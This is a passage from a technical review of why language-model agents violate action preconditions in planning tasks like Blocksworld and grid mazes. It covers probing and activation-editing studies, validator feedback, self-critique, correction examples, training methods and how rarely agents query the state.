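*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's actions with the state decoded from its activations. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes toward a goal, showing it the whole grid before every move. A probe reconstructed the map from the activations at the end of the prompt, with about 70 to 76 percent of the cells correct. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and on the real one.

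On average, 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves wrong on the real grid, 58 percent would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, which would make them equivalent to state-tracking failures.

However, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 percent were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. The model must often have had information that the probe missed. Some wrong moves will also fit an inaccurate map by chance, since there are only four directions and two are often equally good. Judging the 58 percent figure would require knowing how often wrong moves fit a map with the same number of random errors.

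The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by shifting the agent or the goal to another cell and copying activations from the altered grid into a run on the original. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers together did change it, but only at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the answer. Neither result is more than a little evidence that the decoded map determines the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and the last layer's activation just before the answer directly determines the answer.

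The 456 failures don't show that the model ignores the map either. In Othello, later layers could undo an edit to a single layer. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons in writing before it moves and has usually chosen a move by the end of that reasoning, so an edit to one layer may not be enough to override what it has written.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the agent's action. Adding a vector associated with a particular action to the activations of up to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that action only 3.6 percent of the time, the same as adding a random vector. Replacing the whole activations at those tokens worked in 20.8 percent of cases at the best layer. The paper notes that these results don't show that the model doesn't use the information. *STAGE* (2026) includes the same caution about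 its results for a robot-control model. Copying one layer's activations from a run with a different target did not, on average, bring the robot's action closer to the one for that target.

For planners that write out their states, editing the text may be more informative. A researcher could change "the hand is holding C" to "the hand is empty" and see whether the model tries to pick up another block. This would show whether the model's actions depend on the written state, but not whether they also depend on something inside the network.

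### Probes that work out the answer themselves

These comparisons assume that the probe decodes something the network has computed. Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 warning that a flexible probe can score well by memorizing the labels in its training data. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which the experimenter assigns each distinct input a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent random labels, so any success must come from the probe. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

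A control test in Blocksworld could randomly label each opening sequence of actions "true" or "false". If a probe learned these labels as well as it learned clear(A), its score on clear(A) would be weak evidence that the model represents that fact. The test works best when the same sequences appear in both the training and test data, as they often do in short plans with few blocks.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one addresses a different problem, which is that even random layers preserve some information about their input. In Othello, probes did much better on the trained network. Ma and Rui also used ordinary text as a control. Their probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the success at the line break was specific to rhyming.

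Arghal and colleagues trained decoders with one, two and four layers to predict the model's next ten moves, all at once so that the decoder couldn't build each prediction on the one before. They argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a larger one should do better, but the four-layer decoder did not consistently do so. However, the decoders trained on only 3,000 routes, so the largest may have overfitted. The two-layer decoder also did better than the one-layer decoder, so it may have worked out part of the route itself.

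A probe can also be too simple to show what the network contains. The map probe received an activation and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted what was in that cell. A linear probe adds separate contributions from the activation and the coordinates, so a change in the activation shifts its scores by the same amount in every cell. It therefore can't use the activation to place the goal in a particular cell. On 11-by-11 grids, the linear probe scored 39 percent and a nonlinear one 76 percent. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe would have failed however the model encoded it.

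Allchin's preliminary tests show how a decoded state can mislead. Qwen2.5-3B received up to eight symbols that spelled a binary number, and the hidden state was that number's remainder after division by seven. The prompt didn't state this rule. Yet before the model was trained on the task, a linear probe identified the state with 87 percent accuracy, where chance was 14 percent. Nothing had required the model to compute the remainder, so the probe must have learned the rule from its own training labels and applied it to the model's representation of the symbols.

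After one training run, the model's reward fell to 6 percent of the best possible, which was worse than random play, while the probe still scored 78 percent. The probe's score was no higher than before training, so it isn't evidence of a severe readout failure, in which the model learns the state but fails to use it. Allchin recommends comparing such scores with those of the original model instead of with chance.

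### What researchers have tested in Blocksworld

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, did an early study of what a language model uses when it plans in Blocksworld. They fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on problems with four to six blocks and at most six steps. They made the task easier by supplying the type of action, such as "pick-up", and the correct earlier steps, so the model only had to fill in the color of a block. Because the supplied actions already alternated between picking up and stacking, the model could not make the mistake in plan 2, where the hand picks up a block while already holding another.

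On the hardest problems, Llama 2 completed 61 percent of plans correctly and Vicuna 63 percent. The researchers analyzed 400 problems that the models had solved. They trained some probes to identify what was above and below each block, and others to predict the colors the model would name in later steps. The probes for block positions did worse at the sixth step than at the second. The models may have gradually lost track of the blocks, but any such loss caused no errors in these plans, which were all correct.

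A probe at the first step could predict the color in the sixth step 51 percent of the time. Men and colleagues see this as evidence that the models look ahead. The probe's accuracy may partly come from the goal, which is stated in the prompt, since the last block to move often ends up on top of a goal tower. Men and colleagues report no control task that would help separate these explanations.

They also tested whether the models used the earlier steps. Attention finds relevant words by comparing a query with each word's key, a vector computed from the word's activation. The researchers set the keys of all the colors in the earlier steps to zero and then restored one step at a time. With only the second step restored, the probability of the correct color in the sixth step was 24 percentage points higher than with none restored. So the models did use the earlier steps. The test doesn't show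 that they used the block positions that the probes decoded, because it hides past actions without changing where any block appears to be. It also may not hide those actions completely, since a word with a key of zero still receives some attention.

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that edits a language model's internal representation of the state in a Blocksworld or other PDDL problem and checks which actions follow. Emami and colleagues used probes but made no edits, and Kharlapenko and colleagues added vectors to QwQ that changed its representation of action names rather than block positions. Similar edits have worked in a different kind of network, a game-playing agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports using vectors from probes to change the agent's internal plan to a worse one, which the agent then carried out.

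A version for language models could use the three-block problem, where C is on A and the goal is to put A on B. The correct first action is unstack(C, A). If an edit made the activations represent C as on the table and A as clear, the best first action would be pick-up(A), which violates a precondition in the real problem. A planner that used the edited positions should make this mistake, and random edits of the same size should not cause it. The test needs to ask for the best action because a planner, unlike the Othello network, doesn't give similar probabilities to all legal moves.

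Researchers would first have to find the layers and tokens where this edit changes the action in plans the model normally gets right. They could then make the same edit in plans where the model violates a precondition. If the probe gave the correct state just before the violation but the edit no longer affected the action, a readout failure would be the most likely explanation. If the edit didn't work in successful plans either, the researchers would probably have been editing the wrong copy of the state.

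## Correcting models with a validator's feedback

Researchers can also tell a model what was wrong with its plan and check whether its next plan avoids the mistake. Unlike editing activations, this doesn't require access to the model's internals. How much they learn about the cause of the mistake depends on the feedback they give.

In plan 2 of the three-block problem, the hand picks up A while still holding C. If the model corrects the plan after being told only that "the hand is holding C", it had probably lost track of the state. If it needs to be told that "picking up a block requires an empty hand", it probably had the rule wrong. If "this plan is wrong" is enough, the model already had access to both the state and the rule, so the cause was a readout failure or a random slip. VAL's usual message, that pick-up(A) failed because `handempty` was false, gives both the rule and the state,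 so a model that corrects its plan after reading it could have had any of these problems.

### Sending errors back to GPT-4

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld problems and up to 15 attempts at each. After a wrong plan, GPT-4 received VAL's account of the first inapplicable action and its unmet preconditions, or of the unmet goals if the plan could run. It solved 88 problems this way, compared with 40 when it had a single attempt. The researchers also varied how much the feedback said:

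| Feedback | Problems solved | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Whether the plan was correct | 37 of 50 | 5.38 |
| The first error as well | 43 of 50 | 4.18 |
| All the errors as well | 43 of 50 | 4.42 |

Most of the improvement came with the least informative feedback, a message that GPT-4's plan was wrong. With only that message, GPT-4 solved 74 percent of the problems, so it could often find a correct plan without new information about the rules or the state. A fixed misunderstanding of the rules can't explain its first failures on problems it later solved this way.

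GPT-4 kept failing on other problems. If the 13 unsolved problems each used all 15 attempts, the 37 solved ones took only two attempts on average. If attempts were independent and each had a 40 percent chance of success, only about one problem in 2,000 would remain unsolved after 15 attempts. GPT-4 therefore seems to have repeated its mistakes on particular problems, perhaps partly because the researchers had turned off the randomness in its output.

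Naming the first error reduced the number of unsolved problems from 13 to 7. This drop would make sense if some of the repeated mistakes came from a wrong fact or rule, but with only 50 problems it could be chance. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback matters little. Listing all the errors did no better than naming the first, as expected if the later errors mostly result from the first.

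Even broken plans could be useful starting points. In the companion study to PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models' plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan by local search. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from these plans than when it started from an empty or random plan.

### GPT-4 as its own validator

A model that can recognize its own violations shouldn't need VAL. In the self-critique study, the researchers replaced VAL with a second copy of GPT-4, which read the rules, the problem and the plan, and either approved the plan or explained what was wrong with it. This system solved 55 of the 100 problems, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had a single attempt at each. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

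The checker approved 54 of the 55 final plans that were correct, but also 38 of the 45 that were wrong. The second figure probably understates GPT-4's ability to check plans. The system stopped as soon as the checker approved a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had approved. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans in total, so the checker rejected about 256. The researchers don't report how many of those were wrong, but if most were, the checker caught far more bad plans than it let through. Its approval was still an unreliable signal for when to stop, since 41 percent of the plans it approved were wrong.

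In a readout failure, GPT-4 would compute that an action is inapplicable but write it anyway, so it should catch the mistake when it rereads the plan. Some of the 38 wrong approvals may involve plans that ran but missed the goal. The others are evidence that GPT-4 sometimes failed to detect a violation even when checking was its only task.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to three kinds of reasoning and planning problem. They separated self-criticism into judging a solution, explaining its errors and using the explanation, and found that models did poorly at all three. Because these errors combined, self-criticism often gave worse results than a single guess. An outside verifier improved the results. Models could also do well without any criticism if they made many guesses and the verifier picked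 out a correct one.

These results come from older models. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) returns to the idea by prompting the model to reason through the plan before giving a verdict. On ACPBench Hard, Qwen3.5-27B located the first inapplicable action in a sequence 93 percent of the time, so poor checking is no longer true of all language models.

### Correcting a single step

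In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) used a simulator to correct the model before the test instead of during it. Their prompt describes a program with named steps, such as "list the applicable actions" and "apply an action", but leaves out the code. The model has to write the trace the program would print, a record of its steps that includes the state and the applicable actions at every point in the plan.

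The researchers ran the model on a set of training problems. For each plan, the simulator found the first action that was inapplicable in the true state and listed every action that was applicable there. A program then added the state and the correct list to the prompt as an example. The examples accumulated over the training problems, but the model's weights did not change. The model received no help from the simulator at test time.

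Their version of Blocksworld has five blocks and no hand. Each action moves a block directly from one block to another, from a block to the table, or from the table to a block. The mistake in plan 2 therefore can't occur, but the one in plan 1 can. In the three-block problem, where C starts on A, a model might begin by moving A onto B. In Kumar and Cohen's format, the correction would look like this:

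```
>>> get_applicable_actions({on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(B), clear(C)})
{move-b-to-t(C, A), move-b-to-b(C, A, B), move-t-to-b(B, C)}
```

The first line gives the state. The second lists the three applicable actions: moving C from A to the table, moving C from A onto B, and moving B from the table onto C. The correction leaves out the attempted move and the reason it was impossible. The model has to infer from the example that A can't move while C is on top of it.

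The main tests used DeepSeek V3 on 100 problems in each domain. In the grid domain, an agent has to walk from one room to another through a single doorway, and a plan is executable if the agent never hits a wall or leaves the grid.

| Method | Blocksworld, executable | Blocksworld, reached the goal | 8×8 grid, executable | 8×8 grid, reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 10% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
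| Similar solved problems (20,000 characters) | 32% | 32% | 21% | 9% |
| Vote among five plans | 31% | 31% | 59% | 45% |
| Alternating thoughts and actions | 46% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Up to five rounds of self-revision | 49% | 49% | 51% | 44% |
| Validator feedback at run time | 51% | 51% | 55% | 45% |
| Trace format alone | 50% | 48% | 40% | 33% |
| Trace format and corrections from 60 problems | 68% | 66% | 89% | 89% |

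GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts to reach its 88 percent, whereas DeepSeek V3 could revise its plan only once. This difference may explain DeepSeek V3's low score with validator feedback at run time. Kumar and Cohen describe this method as an upper bound on what perfect self-checking could achieve, but a single retry is not enough to establish that bound.

### Why the trace format helps

The trace format alone raised the share of executable Blocksworld plans from 10 to 50 percent. The model writes the state after every action, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it from the whole plan, which should reduce state-tracking failures. It also lists the applicable actions before choosing one, which should reduce readout failures because it has to compare the state with the rules. The format does much less to correct a wrong rule, so the increase fits a state-tracking or readout failure better than a rule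 failure. The result can't distinguish between the first two because the trace includes both the state and the list of actions. Testing traces with only the state or only the list would distinguish them.

Other parts of the prompt could also explain the jump. For Blocksworld, it includes a method of moving misplaced blocks to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, which leaves less state to track. It also tells the model to check preconditions before suggesting an action.

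Unlike the instructions-only prompt, the trace prompt also contains solved examples. Two other methods put solved examples in the prompt too. Retrieving similar problems produced 32 percent executable plans, and voting among five plans produced 31 percent. By comparison with these two methods, the trace format and the solving method together may account for about 20 of the 40 points. Some plans written without examples may also have failed because the model didn't know exactly how to format the actions.

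Self-revision and alternating thoughts with actions both worked almost as well as the trace format on Blocksworld. All three may have helped by making the model work through the plan in smaller steps or go over it again. During self-revision, the model received no outside information, so if it repaired violations, it must have had the rules and been able to work out the state. This is evidence for readout failures or random slips in DeepSeek V3's first plans, though the study doesn't show how many violations each round of revision removed.

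A similar format had hardly helped GPT-4 on PlanBench. GPT-4's ordinary prompt already contained a solved example, but even DeepSeek V3's 20-point gain is far larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have been worse at writing correct states, or the solving method in Kumar and Cohen's prompt may have produced the larger gains.

### What the corrections add

Corrections from 60 training problems raised DeepSeek V3's share of executable Blocksworld plans from 50 to 68 percent. With 100 test problems, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, about half of the training plans contained violations, which gives about 30 corrections. Five blocks can form 501 arrangements, so the corrections covered about 6 percent of them. The model probably had to generalize from these examples to do better on the test problems.

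This is weaker evidence of rule failures than it first appears. Each correction shows how a state determines the applicable actions, but if the model had simply been missing a precondition, 30 examples that contradict its mistake should have removed most of the resulting violations. Yet 32 percent of its plans still contained a violation. It is more likely that DeepSeek V3 knew the rules but applied them unreliably, or that many of the remaining violations came from wrong states.

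The simulator supplies the true state and the correct list of actions whether the model got the state or a rule wrong, so the corrections can't show how often the state was wrong. The traces could separate the causes, because the model writes down each stage. If the written state was wrong before the first violation, the model had lost track of the state or had an action's effect wrong. If the state was right but the list included an inapplicable action, the model had misapplied a precondition. If both were right and the model chose an action that wasn't on the list, the failure was in readout. Kumar and Cohen report how many plans contained a violation but don't divide the violations by cause.

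On the grid, the corrections raised the share of executable plans from 40 to 89 percent. They raised it from 19 to 73 percent even when the prompt contained no map, so they must have conveyed much of the layout. A correction for one cell shows where the walls around that cell are, and this remains useful for any other problem with the same walls. The corrections may therefore help in a different way on the grid than in Blocksworld, which has no such layout to learn.

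Kumar and Cohen tested the corrections more closely on a 10×10 maze with Claude Haiku 4.5, again using 60 training problems. All the maze problems had the same walls and differed only in the start and goal. The table shows the share of plans that were executable for each kind of example in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | With a map | Without a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First error in each plan | 59% | 32% |
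| All errors | 56% | 36% |
| Last error | 48% | 24% |
| Correct answers for random states | 52% | 8% |

Without a map, examples based on the model's errors were far better than random ones, probably because they described the parts of the maze that the model tried to cross. With a map, the difference in success rates was much smaller and not significant. Blocksworld is closer to the maze with a map, since the prompt gives the complete starting state. If the same result holds there, the corrections don't need to target particular gaps in the model's knowledge. They may work mainly by repeatedly showing how to get from a state to a list of applicable actions.

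The answers have to be right, however. In another test with a map, the researchers corrupted each answer with a probability of 50 percent, by adding a wrong move, removing a correct one or replacing one with another. The share of plans that reached the goal fell from 55 to 35 percent. It was 31 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the answers instead of the simulator. A fairly strong model was therefore about as poor a source of corrections as the corrupted simulator, even though it only had to list the legal moves from one cell. Corrections also helped when they were written as ordinary English notes. Adding them to a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of executable plans from 26 to 63 percent.

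The corrections helped less when the model had more to track. Kumar and Cohen tested layouts from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a warehouse. The corrections raised the share of executable plans from 21 to 63 percent with the boxes removed, and from 19 to 46 percent with one box to push. The version with a box has extra actions and rules as well as a second moving object, but the smaller gain is consistent with the corrections not fixing state-tracking failures.

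### Do models fail to use rules in the prompt?

Kumar and Cohen conjecture that models break constraints because they don't consistently access the relevant knowledge in the prompt. They note that models do well in mathematics and programming, where the necessary knowledge is general enough to learn in training. This explanation is closest to a readout failure in which the network encodes the rule and the state but doesn't combine them before it outputs an action. It could also describe an intermittent rule failure, in which the model has the right rule at one step but not the next.

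The grid results fit the conjecture better than they fit a state-tracking explanation. Only the agent's position changes, and each move changes one coordinate by one, so the model has little to track. Yet when DeepSeek V3 had only the instructions and the map, 84 percent of its plans hit a wall or left the grid. The model has to look up the walls in the prompt at every step, and it seems to fail at this lookup.

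The Blocksworld results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. DeepSeek V3 has surely learned in training that a block can't move while another block is on top of it, so it shouldn't need the prompt for this rule. If the main difficulty were access to knowledge found only in the prompt, the model should have done better on Blocksworld than on the grid, but with instructions only it did slightly worse. It still had to find the starting positions in the prompt and then update them, so trouble reading or tracking the state would explain this result more easily than trouble with the rules.

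### Training on corrected states

Feedback can also change the model's weights. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called PDDL-Instruct. In the first phase, the model learns from correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't applicable. In the second, it writes its own plans, listing the preconditions it has checked and the state after every action. VAL checks the plans, and the model trains on the results for up to 15 rounds.

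The second phase penalizes wrong states directly. For each step, the penalty is

|s \ s′| + |s′ \ s| + 0.1f,

where s is the state the model wrote and s′ is the correct one. The first two terms count the facts that it wrongly included or left out, and f is 1 if the action violated a precondition. One wrong fact therefore costs as much as ten precondition violations. If a model wrote that the hand was empty after unstack(C, A), the false fact alone would cost 1, while the pick-up(A) that followed would add only 0.1 for its violation. A further stage trains the model on whether the whole plan was correct.

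The table shows the share of 100 test problems per domain that Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, "binary" feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
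| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

A successful plan has to be executable, so at most 6 percent of the fully trained model's Blocksworld plans contained a violation. The training clearly removed most violations, but it changed too much at once to show what had caused them. Even the first-phase explanations list both the preconditions and the state after each action, so both phases teach the rules and state tracking together.

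The model still did 30 points worse on renamed Blocksworld than on the ordinary version. As in the earlier renaming tests, either rule failures or state-tracking failures could explain the gap.

Verma and colleagues compared detailed feedback with "binary feedback", which is supposed to report only whether an action was valid. In their printed example, however, the binary feedback also names the action that failed and includes VAL's log of every fact that changed before the violation. The detailed version adds the unmet precondition and an explanation of each step. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to explain why an action failed when the feedback already identifies that action.

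For Llama-3, the extra detail added 5 points on Blocksworld, 7 on Logistics and 15 on renamed Blocksworld. The first two gains could be chance, but the third is less likely to be, and GPT-4 showed the same 15-point gain. If models often have the rules wrong when the names are unfamiliar, naming the unmet precondition should help most on renamed problems. The GPT-4 results need some caution, because outside researchers can't normally train that model with their own penalty formula, and the study says only that access was limited.

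One of the printed training examples itself contains a precondition violation. It gives the correct reason a plan fails, which is that the hand isn't holding block a, but the recommended steps are to pick up a, stack it on b, pick up b and stack b on c. The third step is impossible because a is on top of b. Llama-3's final score suggests that such mistakes were rare or did little harm.

Emami and colleagues also trained models to write the state after every action, but this often made the plans worse. They trained only on correct plans and gave no feedback on the states the models wrote. That difference could explain why the training by Verma and colleagues worked so much better, though they didn't test a version that wrote states without feedback.

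### Learning to go back

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained a model to abandon a failed plan partway through and return to an earlier step. Qwen3-4B wrote new continuations of partial solutions, and a validator labeled them. The failed continuations became training examples in which the model goes back and gives the reason. For plan 2, the model would learn to return to the point just after unstack(C, A) and explain that it could not pick up A because the hand was not empty.

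On Blocksworld problems with up to 12 blocks, the model trained this way solved 50 percent, compared with 29 percent for one trained only on correct plans. The test plans had up to 42 actions, while the training problems needed at most 16. The model went back between four and five times per problem on average, but it returned to the last correct step before the mistake only 14 percent of the time.

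Going back doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement, since it helped with only a little over 11 percent of the nearly 700 problems that only this model solved. The validated continuations also gave the model more successful examples to learn from, and these probably covered states that the original plans never reached. Long and colleagues found that wider coverage made a small model better at identifying applicable actions, and the same could have happened here. However, the main results are counts of solved problems, so the improvement may partly reflect better progress toward the goal rather than fewer precondition violations.

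## Agents that could check the state before acting

In Kumar and Cohen's tests, the model received run-time feedback only after its plan had failed. An agent that acts one step at a time can ask for the true state before acting. If it still tries to pick up a covered block, the reason may be that it didn't check the state, rather than that it couldn't track the blocks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave language models the option to check and found that they rarely used it.

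### Fifty tasks with a state query available

The test has ten tasks in each of five domains. Three domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The other two are new. In one, the model assigns web traffic to servers, and in the other, it assigns patients to hospital beds. Two tasks in each domain are impossible. The shortest plans for the rest have 2 to 63 actions, with a range of 4 to 14 in Blocksworld. Only Logistics has tasks that need more than 30.

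The models read the rules in English, and VAL checks every action against a hidden PDDL version. In the offline half of the study, a model receives the full description and returns a whole plan. In the online half, an agent uses tools to read an overview, list the rules, query the current state or act. A successful action returns only an acknowledgment, so the agent must infer the new state or query it. An inapplicable action ends the episode. The instruction states this and directs the agent to query the state first if it is unsure of a fact, such as whether a block is clear.

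An agent could always collect the full description, plan as an offline model would, and then carry out the plan. The limit on calls is high enough for this, and even for a query before every step of a shortest plan. An agent could therefore do at least as well as the same model offline.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose models that don't reason at length because the prompting strategies they wanted to test were designed for such models. All four are far weaker than the models that solve competition-sized tasks, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's best agents fail.

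### What the extra tokens bought

Offline, the researchers compared six strategies. Besides direct prompting, they asked the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought), list subgoals first (Plan-and-Solve) or list the relevant constraints first (Step-Back). Self-Refine has the model correct wrong names and formatting in its own draft. Tree of Thoughts generates several continuations at a time and scores them. Online, ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from badly formed calls, and Critic uses a second call to the same model to approve or reject each action.

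The table averages the four models. The middle columns cover the solvable tasks, and the last counts successes in 40 attempts at impossible ones.

| Method | Tokens per task | No violation | Solved | Impossible tasks recognized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1,500 | 42% | 35% | 2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4,300 | 51% | 48% | 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 48% | 45% | 1 |
| Step-Back | 3,000 | 43% | 39% | 5 |
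| Self-Refine | 7,100 | 43% | 34% | 6 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 34% | 28% | 2 |
| ReAct (online) | 25,600 | 33% | 23% | 5 |
| Reflexion (online) | 28,700 | 33% | 21% | 5 |
| Critic (online) | 45,100 | 34% | 19% | 0 |

Precondition violations were the most common failure everywhere. They ended about two thirds of online episodes on solvable tasks, and 82 percent of such episodes in Blocksworld. The average episode had 5.8 actions, so roughly one proposed action in eight violated a precondition.

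The best offline combination, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. The best online combination, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16. Tree of Thoughts did worse than direct prompting for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens. Chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve produced gains of up to 20 points, but none of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 40 tasks, a gain had to be about 25 points to be significant.

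With Step-Back, the models wrote out the constraints before planning, but the share of plans without a violation hardly changed. This suggests that overlooking a rule was not a common cause of violations, although the models may have written some of the constraints wrongly.

The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. They falsely claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Online, about nine in ten of the attempts that missed the impossibility ended in a violation. These violations may come from the goal even when the agent has the state right. If the goal is a circular tower, with A on B and B on A, an agent that has put A on B and keeps pursuing the goal has to move B from underneath A.

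### How rarely the agents looked

Agents queried the state before only 7.3 percent of their actions. In 58 percent of the episodes with at least one action, they never queried it.

The first figure exaggerates the problem because a single query counts for less in a longer task. In an episode that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o queries the state once, plans four steps and carries them all out correctly. Its inspection rate is 25 percent, but the same sensible behavior on a 20-step task would score 5 percent. The episodes without any query are better evidence that agents fail to check the state.

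In those episodes, the agent may also have lacked information. An offline model has the whole starting state in its prompt, while an online agent gets only a summary from the overview and has to query the state for the complete list of facts. The researchers argue that rare queries can't explain why agents did worse than offline models, because offline models make no queries at all. They blame overconfident commitment, meaning that agents act on beliefs they seldom check, one step at a time, before they have a complete plan. That may be right, but an agent that never reads the full starting state could do worse for that reason alone.

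### Would an agent know that it should look?

An agent that wrongly represents the hand as empty has no particular reason to query the state before picking up A. The missing query explains why the agent didn't catch its error, though the error is still a state-tracking failure. So the unused query is consistent with a wrong internal state but doesn't favor that explanation over others. An agent that has the rule wrong would also have no reason to query, and in a readout failure the query would only repeat what the network already encodes.

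An agent doesn't have to suspect a specific mistake to have a reason to look, however. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply a standard rule from decision theory: gather information when the expected improvement in the later decision exceeds the cost. For a fatal violation, this comes to roughly

q × V > c,

where q is the probability that a query would prevent a violation at the next step, V is the value of keeping the episode alive and c is the cost of the query. Since about one action in eight was inapplicable, q could have been as high as 12 percent, and a query cost one call. An agent with an accurate idea of its own error rate would probably have looked often. A confident agent puts q near zero. The instruction also told agents to look when unsure, so an agent that felt sure and never looked was following it.

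Liu and colleagues suggest separating three abilities: noticing that the evidence is inadequate, choosing how to improve it, and using the result. One could run the same tasks twice, once telling agents to query the state before every action and once only making the query available. If the instruction nearly eliminated violations, most of them would have happened because agents had the state wrong or hadn't read it. If violations continued, the agents would either have the rules wrong or fail to use a state they had just read.

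The existing records allow a rougher comparison between actions that followed a query and actions that didn't, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give no violation rate for either group. Counting the violations that occurred without a query would reveal little, because about 93 percent of actions had no query, and the same would be true of violations if queries made no difference. Agents that query the state only when unsure would also do so before the harder steps, which could make queries seem useless or even harmful.

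Like GPT-4's checks of its own plans, the Critic results are some evidence about readout. The critic had the same history as the agent, yet violations ended 66 percent of episodes, compared with 67 percent under ReAct. This fits a wrong or missing state better than a failure to read out a correct one. But most of the critic's instructions concerned repeated mistakes and badly formed calls, so it may not have checked preconditions carefully. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15 percent of Critic episodes on solvable tasks ran out of calls.

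The agents' written reasoning might give more evidence of what they believed about the state. In the printed episode, GPT-4o correctly notes that a server "has zero load" before switching it off, though it hasn't queried the state since moving the traffic. Comparing such remarks with the true state just before each violation would show how often the agent had lost track.

### Showing the state after every action

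In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) used a simulator that returned the full state after every action, so the agent didn't have to choose whether to check it. An inapplicable action didn't end the attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld tasks this way and 65 when it wrote whole plans, but working step by step used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task.

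Göbel and colleagues compared seeing the state with getting many fresh tries, so their results don't show how much seeing the state helps by itself. The whole-plan version could start again after every failed plan until its three minutes ran out, and it made a median of 15 attempts on the tasks it never solved. The step-by-step agent failed 34 tasks. It ran out of time on 28 and abandoned the other six as unsolvable, although the whole-plan version solved four of those six. The study measured success, plan length and cost, which don't show how often the agent tried an inapplicable action when it could see the correct state.

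They suggest that the gain was small because the agent had to judge its own progress. The simulator reported whether each action had worked and whether the goal was reached, but not whether a step had brought the goal closer. An agent can keep choosing applicable actions for a long time without reaching the goal.

### Planning in a world the model can simulate

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting with planning more directly. Each model reads a complete description of a grid, including the coordinates of every object. In one task, it predicts where an agent will end up after a given sequence of actions. In another, it writes a sequence that takes the agent to a red ball. The revised version covers seven models, some much newer than GPT-4o.

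| Model | Prediction, all | Prediction, 26 or more actions | Planning, all | Planning, more than 30 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% | 93% | 75% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 77% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 74% | 71% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 47% | 32% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 5% | 7% | 0% |

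All the models ran at their default reasoning settings, which differ a lot. On average, GPT-5.4 answered the planning questions in 4 to 8 seconds, depending on the size of the grid, while Kimi took about four to five minutes. More reasoning might well improve GPT-5.4's ranking.

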